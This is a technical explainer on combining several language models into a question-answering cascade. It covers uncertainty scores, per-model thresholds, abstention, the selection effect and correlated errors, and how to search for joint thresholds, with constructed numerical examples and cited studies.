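# Routing queries among several language models with uncertainty thresholds and abstention

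## Uncertainty scores, abstention and passing a query to another model

Threshold routing with abstention combines several language models into one question-answering system. A language model's output is fluent whether or not it is true, so the system gives each answer an uncertainty score, which should be lower when the answer is more likely to be right. Each model has a threshold, the highest score at which the system accepts that model's answer. If the score is above the threshold, the system passes the query to another model. If no model's answer qualifies, the system abstains, meaning it declines to answer.

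The design combines two older ideas, abstention and the cascade. Abstention goes back to Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, which dealt with the optical reading of business documents, according to *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025). A cascade tries a cheap model first and a more expensive one only when the first answer seems doubtful. *FrugalGPT* (Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early cascade of language models, used a small fine-tuned model to predict whether an answer was correct. Its purpose was to save money, and abstention came into such systems later.

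### Scoring one answer

There are four common ways to score a model's answer to a question such as "Which metal has the lowest melting point?" (the correct answer is mercury). The probabilities and counts in this example are illustrative.

If the question comes with lettered options, the score can be an entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread. The model assigns each letter a probability of being the next token, such as 0.70 for mercury, 0.15 for gallium, 0.10 for caesium and 0.05 for lead. The entropy is −Σ p log p over the options, which here is 0.91 with natural logarithms. It would be 0.17 if mercury had 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and it reaches its maximum of 1.39 when all four options are equally likely. This score requires no model calls beyond the one that produces the answer, provided the operator can see the probabilities. For interfaces that hide them, Wang, Aniri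 and colleagues (2026), in *A Linear Expectation Constraint for Selective Prediction and Routing with False-Discovery Control*, drew 20 further answers per question and used the frequency of each letter instead.

For free-text answers, which have no fixed list of options, the simplest uncertainty score is the negative log-probability of the whole answer, −log p(y | x), where x is the query and y the answer. This score is a sum over tokens, so longer answers tend to score as more uncertain. If every token has probability 0.9, a six-token answer scores 0.63 and a twelve-token answer with the same content scores 1.26. Dividing each score by the number of tokens gives 0.105 for both. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this correction has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

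A model can spread its probability over "Mercury", "It's mercury" and "The metal is mercury" and look uncertain when only the phrasing varies. Semantic entropy, proposed by Farquhar and colleagues, measures the spread over meanings instead. The system samples several answers per query (ten in their main experiments) and puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. It then adds up the probability in each cluster and takes the entropy over clusters. A discrete version needs no token probabilities because it uses the share of answers in each cluster. Suppose seven answers name mercury, two gallium and one caesium, all in different words. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 0.80. Treating the ten strings as different answers would give 2.30. The discrete version performed about as well as the original in their tests.

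Semantic entropy takes extra computation to sample several answers and check which ones entail each other. A second language model can do the entailment checks. The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of each existing cluster, in both directions, so ten answers that all agree take 18 checks and ten that all differ take up to 90. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) instead groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. Both methods depend on a judgement about what counts as the same answer. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some sampled answers gave only the year a broadcaster launched a service and others gave the full date. The algorithm treated these as different meanings, which made the score too high.

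The remaining way to score uncertainty is to ask the model about its answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer with two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability the model gives to the first option is P(True), and one minus P(True) can serve as the uncertainty score. Results on short-answer tasks improved when the prompt also showed five sampled answers. The basic form takes one more short call. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also uses a version that repeats the call and counts how often the reply is "True", which works without token probabilities but needs more calls. A simpler method is to have the model state a probability in words or figures.

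| Score | Extra work per query | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over options | none, or about 20 one-token samples | required, unless sampled |
| Probability of the answer | none | required |
| Semantic entropy | about 10 further answers, plus entailment checks | not required in the discrete version |
| P(True) | one short call, or several | required, unless sampled |

*The Origins of Stochasticity*, a survey by Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), sorts such methods by the resources they need. The least demanding methods need a single call or arithmetic on existing output, the middle group needs several calls or an outside evaluator, and the most demanding need training or several copies of a model. Limited access to a model can also restrict the choice. *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images and text, could compute only sampling-based scores for Google's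 Gemini models. A system of several models repeats the extra work for each model it tries, and sampling ten further answers to every query makes a small model more expensive than its price per token suggests.

### Coverage and error for one model

When a single model answers only if its uncertainty score is at or below a threshold, coverage is the share of all queries that it answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. In conformal prediction, a branch of statistics, "coverage" instead means the probability that a set of answers contains the correct one. Many papers use selective risk, the average loss over accepted answers. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) notes that selective risk equals selective error when a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0.

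Raising the threshold changes both coverage and selective error. In an example with ten queries sorted from lowest to highest uncertainty score, the fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth answers are wrong. A threshold that admits four answers gives 40% coverage and no error. Admitting the fifth gives 50% coverage and 20% error. Admitting seven gives 70% coverage and about 14% error (one in seven), so error can fall as coverage grows. Admitting all ten gives the model's overall error rate, 40%. The risk-coverage curve plots selective error against coverage. At full coverage, every score gives this model the same error, but a better score gives lower error at partial coverage. A perfect score would admit the six right answers first and reach 60% coverage with no error.

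The choice of score can greatly affect the error rate. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared two scores on the same trained image classifier: the network's highest output value, and the variation in its output when parts of the network are switched off at random. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

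### Chow's rule and its later forms

Chow's rule picks a point on the curve by assigning a penalty to abstention. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of c, then answering a query whose chance of error is r has an average penalty of r. The system should therefore answer when r is below c and abstain when r is above it. With c = 0.2, it answers whenever the chance of being right exceeds 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability does not matter beyond that, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

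The rule compares a true probability with a penalty for abstaining, and both can be hard to determine in practice. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that exact probabilities are never available. Geifman and El-Yaniv illustrate the difficulty of setting the penalty with the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver.

Later formulations replace the penalty for abstaining with a limit. One maximises coverage while keeping selective error at or below a target α, and the other minimises selective error while keeping coverage at or above a floor. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's cost model, assuming the distribution of queries and right answers is known. The system accepts an answer when its chance of error is below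 some cutoff and rejects it when above. If many queries have a chance of error exactly at the cutoff, the system may have to accept a random fraction of them.

The cutoff differs between the formulations. Under an error limit it is usually higher than α, because easy queries lower the average error and leave room to answer harder ones. Suppose half of all queries have a 1% chance of error and half have a 9% chance, with α at 5%. Answering everything gives a selective error of exactly 5%, so the best strategy is to answer even the queries with a 9% chance of error. Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.05 would answer only the queries with a 1% chance of error.

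### Ranking answers and stating probabilities

Franc and colleagues show that an uncertainty score can replace the chance of error when setting a cutoff if it ranks queries in the same order, even if its values differ from the actual probabilities. Any cutoff on the chance of error then has a matching cutoff on the score that splits the queries in the same way. Probability calibration is a separate property that requires stated probabilities to be correct. For example, 80% of answers with a stated 80% chance of being right should be right.

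A score can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and it can separate them well despite poor calibration. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives the example of a score that always equals the model's overall accuracy. If the model is right on 60% of queries and the stated probability is always 0.6, calibration is perfect, but a threshold can only accept every answer or none. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated source ruins calibration but preserves the order of the answers, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same. In a milder case, Kadavath and colleagues found that putting more worked examples in the P(True) prompt mainly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

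The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On 1,500 short factual questions, Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and measured 0.825 for agreement among 16 sampled answers, 0.596 for P(True) and 0.559 for a stated probability. P(True) and the stated probability were near certainty for almost every answer, right or wrong, so a threshold on either score does little to separate the two. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a sampling method ranked answers best, though on older models. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without clustering.

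The tests by Ou and colleagues give weaker support for drawing extra samples. For a small Qwen model on trivia questions, semantic entropy reached 0.699, while perplexity, a per-token form of the answer's probability that needs no extra samples, reached 0.710. Across four small models and seven measures, two scores for agreement among samples ranked best, but the plain probability of the whole answer came next. Clustering by meaning may have gained nothing on the trivia questions because the answers were short and left little room for rewording. Farquhar and colleagues used full-sentence answers. Sampling seems worth the extra computation for longer answers, but for short ones an operator would do well to first try a score that needs no extra samples.

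An operator who needs probabilities can often derive them from the scores afterwards. Zellinger and colleagues fit a logistic regression on about 300 examples to convert a raw token probability into an estimated probability that the answer is correct. When such a regression uses a single score and has a positive slope, it keeps the answers in the same order, so it cannot improve a poor ranking.

### The rule for several models

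The system tries models 1 to M in order. Model m's answer to query x has uncertainty score uₘ(x), and the model's threshold is λₘ. The system accepts the answer of the first model for which uₘ(x) ≤ λₘ, and abstains if there is no such model.

Suppose two models are available for the question about metals, both with semantic entropy as the score. Model 1 scores 0.80, above its threshold of 0.50, so the system rejects its answer and passes the query to model 2. Nine of model 2's ten sampled answers are mercury and one is gallium, for a score of 0.33. The system answers "mercury" if model 2's threshold, λ₂, is 0.40, but abstains if λ₂ is 0.30, even though mercury is correct.

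Two indicators describe the outcome of each query. S is 1 if the system answers, that is, if at least one model's score is at or below its threshold, and 0 otherwise. Z is 1 if the system answers and the accepted answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise. In the example S = 1 and Z = 0 with the looser threshold, and both are 0 with the stricter one. Writing E for the average over queries, coverage is E[S]. Selective error is the probability of a wrong answer given that there is an answer:

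Pr(wrong | S = 1) = Pr(wrong and S = 1) / Pr(S = 1) = E[Z] / E[S].

Wang and colleagues use this notation for two models, the number in their experiments, and extend it to M models in an appendix. Since S depends only on whether at least one model qualifies, reordering the models under fixed thresholds leaves coverage unchanged. When several models qualify, the order determines which model's answer is returned, so it affects Z and the cost. Because E[Z] and E[S] each depend on all M thresholds, researchers choose the thresholds together, one for each model, based on their effect on the whole system, and call them joint thresholds.

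A system that follows this rule is a cascade. In a cascade without abstention, the last model has no threshold and always answers. Zellinger and colleagues also study early abstention, in which a model near the start can abstain without passing the query on. A router is any rule that decides which model's answer the system uses, so a cascade is a router that bases its decision on finished answers. A prompt-only router decides before any model has answered. For example, in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) train a model to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it. Such a router avoids generating answers that would be discarded, but it can't use an uncertainty score based on an answer.

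### Calibration sets and exchangeability

An operator chooses thresholds using a calibration set of held-out queries with known correct answers. "Calibration" here does not refer to probability calibration. For every query in the set, the operator needs each model's score and whether its answer was right. This includes models the cascade would not have reached, because changing λ₁ changes which queries go to model 2. A calibration set for M models therefore requires M answers per query, plus any computation needed for the scores.

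Whether an answer counts as correct also depends on a matching rule. For free-text answers, Wang and colleagues by default applied a threshold of 0.6 to the sentence similarity between each answer and the reference. They also tried mutual entailment and a language model as judge. A selective error of 5% is therefore relative to the rule the operator chose.

Applying a threshold from the calibration set to live traffic requires an assumption, usually that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. If 99 calibration queries and the next live query are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the live query has it with probability 1 in 100, ignoring ties. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from one pool. With M models, the condition applies to the full record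 of each query, including all M scores and all M correctness labels. Exchangeability fails if the calibration queries come from exam papers and the live ones from patients, or if a provider updates one of the models after the operator has set the thresholds. The operator could not detect either problem from the calibration set alone.

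## How coverage and error change when different models answer different inputs

Two models that each meet an error target on their own can miss it when combined. In a constructed example with 1,000 queries, model A is cheaper and goes first in a cascade with model B. A's uncertainty score is low, middle or high, and B's is low or high. For each combination of scores, the table gives the number of queries and how many each model gets wrong.

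| A's score | B's score | Queries | A wrong | B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 300 | 12 (4%) | 6 (2%) |
| low | high | 100 | 8 (8%) | 40 (40%) |
| middle | low | 150 | 30 (20%) | 9 (6%) |
| middle | high | 150 | 45 (30%) | 60 (40%) |
| high | low | 100 | 60 (60%) | 25 (25%) |
| high | high | 200 | 140 (70%) | 110 (55%) |
| all | all | 1,000 | 295 (29.5%) | 250 (25.0%) |

A's threshold has four possible settings and B's has three, which makes twelve pairs. Each entry below gives the number of answers out of 1,000 and the selective error.

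| A accepts | B accepts nothing | B accepts low scores | B accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 550, 7.3% | 1,000, 25.0% |
| low scores | 400, 5.0% | 650, 8.3% | 1,000, 22.4% |
| low and middle scores | 700, 13.6% | 800, 15.0% | 1,000, 23.0% |
| everything | 1,000, 29.5% | 1,000, 29.5% | 1,000, 29.5% |

Suppose the error target is 8%. When each model runs alone and answers only queries with low uncertainty scores, A gives 400 answers with 20 wrong (5.0%) and B gives 550 with 40 wrong (7.3%), so both meet the target. In a cascade with the same two thresholds, A answers its 400 queries and passes the other 600 to B, which answers 250 of them and gets 34 wrong. The cascade gives 650 answers with 54 wrong (8.3%), which exceeds the target.

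### The selection effect on later models

An average of 5.0% and 7.3% could not exceed 8%, but 7.3% is the wrong figure for B in a cascade. It is B's error rate over all 550 queries on which B scores low, and A has already answered 300 of those. B would have got only 2% of the 300 wrong. On the 250 that remain, it gets 13.6% wrong. The cascade's selective error is a weighted average that uses this second rate:

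w · Pr(A wrong | u₁ ≤ λ₁) + (1 − w) · Pr(B wrong | u₁ > λ₁ and u₂ ≤ λ₂)

A is model 1, B is model 2, and w is the share of answers that come from A. In the example, w is 400/650, so the combined error rate is (400/650) × 5.0% + (250/650) × 13.6% = 8.3%.

When a small model keeps the easy queries, the large model's error rate rises on the queries it receives. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) describe this as adverse selection in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*. Their formula for a cascade's accuracy therefore uses the distribution of each model's confidence on queries that the previous model rejected. To keep the formula manageable for long cascades, they assume that, of the earlier models, only the immediately preceding one affects this distribution.

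The effect occurs even when B has no threshold. When A answers only the queries with low uncertainty scores, it passes 600 of the 1,000 to B. B gets 34% of those wrong, compared with 25% of all 1,000.

Whether a cascade misses its error target depends on how far the first model's errors fall below its limit. At a target of 8%, the limit for A's 400 answers is 32 errors, and A makes 20, which is 12 below the limit. The limit for B's 250 further answers is 20 errors, and B makes 34, which is 14 above it, so the system exceeds its overall limit by 2 errors. If both models meet a target α alone, the cascade makes at most α times the sum of their separate answer counts in errors. It also gives at least as many answers as the larger of the two counts, so its selective error cannot exceed 2α. Wang and colleagues also found that separately calibrated thresholds missed the target with real models.

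### Correlated errors

The selection effect arises because queries that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. Two models' errors are correlated if both models are wrong on the same query more often than they would be by chance. If errors in the example were independent, both models would be wrong on about 74 queries (29.5% of 25% of 1,000). Even if errors were independent within each row of the first table, both would be wrong on about 115 queries, because B makes many errors in most of the rows where A does.

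*Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* (2024) reports that uncertainty rises on the same multiple-choice questions for Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, though less steeply for the larger models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, even after accounting for company, between more accurate models. The errors of a better second model may therefore be less independent of the first model's than an operator expects, even if the second model comes from another provider.

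When a cascade passes a question from model A to model B, a wrong answer from B counts as the same error whether or not A would have given it too. Shared mistakes matter in a majority vote because a wrong answer can win if enough models give it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

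If every model is wrong on a share β of queries, no router, vote or cascade can be right on more than 1 − β of all queries (Chen, 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*). On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed on the same 17, so β was 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. Measuring pairs is therefore a poor way to estimate β, and it is better to count the queries on which all models fail.

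Abstention lets the system decline queries that no model gets right, so its selective error can be lower than β. At high coverage, however, it can't decline all of them. With β at 5.2%, at most 94.8% of queries can receive a right answer, so a system that answers 98% of all queries must have a selective error of at least 3.3%.

Correlated errors also limit how much a cascade can improve on its second model. The gain comes only from queries where the system keeps A's correct answer and B would have been wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for such cases in grading text against a list of criteria. Their first stage was Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities over fixed answers, and their second was a language model. On the items where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's answer, compared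 with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. With low-priced language models as the second stage, cascades starting with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen using the true labels.

An identity from Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, shows how A's score enters into this. Suppose B answers everything that A passes on. Compare passing on the queries with A's highest uncertainty scores against passing on the same number at random, and average the difference in accuracy over all possible numbers. The result is

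p₁(1 − p₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − p₂(1 − p₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies of A and B. AUROC₁ measures how well A's score ranks A's own answers, and AUROC₂ how well the same score ranks B's answers. The second term counts against the cascade, because a score that picks out queries hard for both models sends B the ones it will also get wrong. In the example, AUROC₁ is 0.83 and AUROC₂ is 0.70, and the average gain is 3.1 percentage points. If A's score were unrelated to B's errors, the gain would be 6.8 points.

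Bouchard tested the identity with simulated scores. The first score's AUROC for the first model's own answers stayed at 0.90, while the scores relied increasingly on difficulty shared by all models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the first score's AUROC for the later answers rose from 0.68 to 0.89, and the gain over passing queries on at random fell from 4.5 to 1.4 points. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the gain fell from 3.2 to −1.8 points, which is worse than random. An operator who compares scores for a cascade should therefore measure both AUROCs.

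### Adding answers and replacing them

With two models, the system abstains only when both uncertainties exceed their thresholds, so coverage is 1 − Pr(u₁ > λ₁ and u₂ > λ₂). Loosening either threshold never turns an answer into an abstention, so coverage rises or stays the same. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this ordering of threshold pairs for a cascade in which a language model first answers from memory and then, if uncertain, with retrieved documents. In the paper's data, the model answered some questions correctly only with retrieval and others only without it.

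The two thresholds affect error differently. Loosening B's threshold only adds B's answers to queries that the system would otherwise decline. Loosening A's threshold also adds answers, but it replaces some of B's answers with A's as well.

Suppose B answers when its uncertainty score is low, and A's threshold loosens from low to middle. A now answers 300 more queries. The system would have declined 150 of them, and A gets 45 of those wrong. B would have answered the other 150 with 9 errors, while A makes 30 errors on them. Total errors rise by 45 + 21, from 54 to 120, and selective error rises from 8.3% to 15.0%. Without the 21 extra errors from A replacing B, selective error would have been 12.4%.

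If B accepts everything, loosening A's threshold adds no answers, and the whole change in error comes from replacement:

| A accepts | Queries that move from B to A | B's errors on them | A's errors on them | System error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | – | – | 25.0% |
| low scores | 400 | 46 | 20 | 22.4% |
| low and middle scores | 300 | 69 | 75 | 23.0% |
| everything | 300 | 135 | 200 | 29.5% |

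*Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues, 2026) derives how error changes when two models, A and B, share the queries without abstention. As A's threshold loosens, error changes in proportion to A's error rate minus B's on queries at the threshold. Error therefore falls while A is more accurate than B on those queries and rises once A is less accurate. As a result, the thresholds that meet a given error limit can form several separate ranges.

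The derivation assumes that the two models' errors are independent, so it treats B's error rate as constant. In the example, B would get 25% wrong on whatever inputs it received, and the predicted error when A accepts low scores would be 17.0%. The actual figure is 22.4%. The general argument still holds if B's error rate at A's threshold replaces its average, but estimates based on independence are too optimistic.

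In measured cascades, error also falls and then rises as more prompts are passed on. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small model passed the prompts it was least certain about to Gemma 4 31B-it, which was less accurate on the task. Accuracy was 92.7% when the small model passed on nothing, 93.4% at 10% and 87.7% at 50%, close to Gemma's 87.5% alone. The gain at 10% amounts to about eight of 1,218 prompts, so it could be chance, and another version of the small model lost accuracy when it passed on 10%. The drop at 50% is much larger. Even a perfect choice of which prompts to pass on would have reached only 95.7%, because Gemma was right on just 37 of the prompts the small model got wrong.

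*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports similar curves for three-model cascades that look for several types of false statement. For three of the types, accuracy peaked when the first model passed 20% to 30% of items to the next model. For another type, passing on any share tested lowered accuracy, so the best rate may depend on the type of input.

### Conditions for the best thresholds

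With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention, as in Chow's rule, the best thresholds minimise

L = E[Z] + c · (1 − E[S])

where Z marks a wrong answer and S marks any answer. Zellinger and colleagues minimise the same sum with a further term for the cost of running the models. If the scores vary continuously, the conditions for an optimum follow from moving each threshold slightly.

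Loosening B's threshold a little affects only queries that A rejected and on which B's score is exactly at λ₂. Each of these changes from an abstention, with penalty c, to an answer that may be wrong. At the optimum the two penalties are equal:

Pr(B wrong | u₁ > λ₁ and u₂ = λ₂) = c

This is Chow's rule for B, restricted to the queries that A passes to it. Because of the selection effect, B's error rate at a given score is usually higher among these queries than among all queries. When it is higher, B needs a stricter threshold in the cascade than it would alone with the same c.

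Loosening A's threshold a little affects the queries on which A's score is exactly at λ₁. Let q be the share of these that B would answer. On that share, A's answer replaces B's, which usually adds errors. On the rest, A's answer replaces an abstention, which is a gain if A's chance of error is below c. At the optimum the loss equals the gain:

q · [Pr(A wrong | u₁ = λ₁, u₂ ≤ λ₂) − Pr(B wrong | u₁ = λ₁, u₂ ≤ λ₂)] = (1 − q) · [c − Pr(A wrong | u₁ = λ₁, u₂ > λ₂)]

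The example has only a few score levels, so a balance occurs only at particular values of c. One is c = 0.14, when B accepts low scores. Of the 400 queries on which A scores low, B would answer 300 and reject 100. On the 300, using A instead of B adds 12 − 6 = 6 errors. On the 100, abstaining has a total penalty of 14, while A would make 8 errors, so using A lowers the total loss by 6. These effects cancel, so L is 0.103 per query with or without A.

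At A's threshold, its chance of error should equal the average penalty of passing the query on, which is q times B's chance of error plus (1 − q) times c. If B's answers to queries near this threshold have a chance of error below c, the average penalty is also below c. A should then accept fewer queries than it would without B, because passing a query on has a lower average penalty than abstaining.

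The results of Wang and colleagues fit this prediction. They set joint thresholds to maximise coverage under an error target of 5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters accepted 20.3% of queries alone and 17.4% with a Llama model behind it. The Llama model accepted another 16.5%, which brought total coverage to 33.9%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 50.7% alone and 48.7% in the pair, where total coverage was only slightly higher, at 51.0%. An error target leads to the same two conditions with some value of c above α. That value can change when a second model is added, so these figures support the prediction but don't isolate its cause.

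Bouchard finds a related condition for routing without abstention under a spending limit. At the best thresholds, the expected gain in accuracy per unit of additional cost is the same for every model that can pass a query on. Otherwise, the operator could gain accuracy for the same money by passing on fewer queries at one threshold and more at another.

All these conditions are necessary for an optimum but may not be sufficient. At c = 0.135, using A alone on low scores gives a total penalty of 101, and changing either threshold by itself increases it. Using B alone on low scores gives a lower penalty of 100.75, but switching from A to B requires changing both thresholds at once, which makes good threshold pairs harder to find.

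### How the best pair changes with the error target

A looser error target allows more answers, but the thresholds that achieve this need not loosen with it. With A first, the pairs with the highest coverage are:

| Error target of at least | A accepts | B accepts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | low scores | nothing | 400 |
| 7.3% | nothing | low scores | 550 |
| 8.3% | low scores | low scores | 650 |
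| 13.6% | low and middle scores | nothing | 700 |
| 15.0% | low and middle scores | low scores | 800 |
| 22.4% | low scores | everything | 1,000 |

At a target error rate of 5%, the best system uses only A, with a low threshold. At 8% it uses only B, and at 10% it uses both, with A's threshold low again. At 22.4% A's threshold tightens from middle to low, because B now answers every input and does better than A on those with middle scores. A slightly looser target can therefore require large changes to the thresholds.

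The jumps partly result from the small number of score levels. At the 8% target, a system that uses both thresholds on a random two-thirds of queries and B alone on the rest would answer about 617 queries on average, with an expected error rate of 8.0%. That is 67 more than B alone, though users may object to a system that decides at random whether to answer. Finer scores would offer intermediate thresholds, but the best pair could still jump, since two distant pairs can have nearly the same coverage at one target and the order of their coverage can reverse at the next.

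Choosing by penalty gives a similar but shorter list. As c rises from 5%, the best pair is A alone on low scores until c reaches 13.3%, then B alone on low scores until 14%, then both models on low scores until 44%. From there until c reaches 52%, the best pair is A on low and middle scores with B on low scores. Above 52%, it is A on low scores with B on all scores. A alone on low and middle scores is not the best pair at any value of c. It appears in the table only because a fixed target rules out mixtures of its neighbours.

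### The ideal rule

Model A has a chance r₁(x) of answering query x incorrectly, and model B has a chance r₂(x). These are also the expected penalties for answering with each model, while abstaining has a penalty of c. If both chances were known for every query, the best rule would be to choose the option with the smallest expected penalty.

Researchers have worked out the two halves of this rule separately. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that a two-model cascade without abstention should pass a query on exactly when r₁(x) − r₂(x) exceeds the cost of running the second model. If the second model is always right, r₂(x) is zero and this becomes Chow's rule. The other half, when to abstain, is Chow's rule applied to the better of the two models.

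In the example, the two scores identify a row of the first table, which gives each model's chance of error. The ideal rule uses the better model in each row and admits rows in order of that model's error rate, from lowest to highest. The table compares this rule with the best threshold pair, leaving out random choice and the cost of running the models.

| Error target | Best threshold pair | Ideal rule |
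|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 answers, 5.0% wrong | 550 answers, 4.2% wrong |
| 8% | 550 answers, 7.3% wrong | 650 answers, 7.4% wrong |
| 10% | 650 answers, 8.3% wrong | 650 answers, 7.4% wrong |
| 15% | 800 answers, 15.0% wrong | 800 answers, 11.6% wrong |
| none | 1,000 answers, 22.4% wrong | 1,000 answers, 20.3% wrong |

Part of the gap exists because the system accepts A's answers before running B. On the 300 queries where both scores are low, A makes 12 errors and B would have made 6. Running B first avoids the 6 extra errors. If each model still answers when its score is low, the system still answers 650 queries, but only 48 answers are wrong (7.4%), which meets the 8% target. However, B then runs on all 1,000 queries instead of 600, while A runs on 450 instead of 1,000.

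The rest of the gap arises because B's threshold does not depend on A's score. When B's score is low, 6% of its answers are wrong if A's score was middle and 25% are wrong if A's score was high, but a single threshold for B accepts both groups or neither. Accepting B's low scores only after a middle score from A would give 550 answers with 29 wrong (5.3%), compared with 7.3% wrong for the same number of answers from B alone. This needs no extra model runs, since A's score is already available when B answers, but the operator has more thresholds to set.

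Closing the gap completely would require running both models on every query, which would eliminate the savings a cascade is meant to provide. It would also require accurate probabilities, because ranking each model's own answers well is not enough to compare r₁(x) with r₂(x).

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, without abstention, a threshold on A's score alone matches the ideal rule if ranking queries by A's chance of error gives the same order as ranking them by A's chance of error minus B's. This condition holds, for example, when B's chance of error is the same on every query. It fails when B is a specialist, because A's uncertainty doesn't indicate whether a query is in B's field.

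One study tested this case with image classifiers. The first model was trained on all the categories of ImageNet, and the second on all the dog images plus a varying fraction of the others. When the second model was trained on all the images, comparing the two models' confidence did little better than a threshold on the first model's confidence. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of the non-dog images, the comparison was clearly better, because the threshold kept sending non-dog images to the dog specialist. The threshold also did worse than the comparison when some training labels were random, because it sent the second model images that neither model could classify.

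To avoid running the second model on every query, the same researchers trained a small network to predict from the first model's output whether the second would do better. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but in one setting the network overfitted its training data and gave no advantage on new images.

Bouchard's results for language models are similarly mixed. One of the scores tested came from a regression that uses the text of the prompt and response to predict how much the next model would improve on the current one. In two-model cascades, it beat all five scores based on token probabilities on three of five benchmarks, by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. It trailed the best of them by 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 1.6 on MMLU. Predicting the second model's advantage is closer to the ideal rule in principle, but an operator should check on held-out queries that it beats a plain threshold.

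## Why several thresholds are hard to search, and how it is done

Once an operator has recorded every model's score and correctness on the calibration set, a program can test a set of thresholds without further model calls by applying them to the recorded scores and counting the answers and errors. The search is hard because there are many combinations of thresholds. With n calibration queries, each threshold has at most n + 1 distinct settings, from accepting nothing to accepting everything, because only the number of the model's scores at or below the threshold matters. M models then have up to (n + 1)^M combinations. The possible orders of the models multiply this number, because the order determines which answer the system returns when several qualify.

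| Models | Threshold combinations for n = 1,000 | Orders | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,002,001 | 2 | 2.0 million |
| 3 | 1,003,003,001 | 6 | 6.0 billion |
| 4 | 1,004,006,004,001 | 24 | 24 trillion |

Checking one combination from scratch takes about n steps. At a billion steps per second, searching a single model order takes one second with two models, 17 minutes with three and 12 days with four.

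Operators often order the models by price, but they may still have to decide which ones to include. Bouchard searched a pool of eight models in order of cost, which gives 28 pairs, 56 sequences of three, 70 of four and 56 of five. Fixing the order can rule out good systems. In the thousand-query example, with an error target of 8%, the best thresholds give 550 answers when A runs first, while running B first allows 650.

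### Why shortcuts fail

Coverage and selective error on a calibration set stay constant until a threshold crosses a recorded score, then jump, so they have no useful slope for the many optimizers that follow one. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proves several such properties for a system that sorts documents by a yes-or-no question. A small model reads extracted passages, then the full document if it is uncertain, and a large model decides the remaining cases. Threshold pairs that route every document the same way have the same cost and error. The set of pairs that meet an error limit is generally not convex, so two pairs can meet the limit when a pair between them does not.

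Binary search fails even with one model, because it tests a middle threshold and discards half the range, which works only if every threshold stricter than an acceptable one is also acceptable. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with a running sum. As the threshold loosens, each newly accepted right answer lowers the sum by α, the target error rate, and each newly accepted wrong answer raises it by 1 − α. A threshold meets the target when the sum is zero or less, but the sum can cross zero many times.

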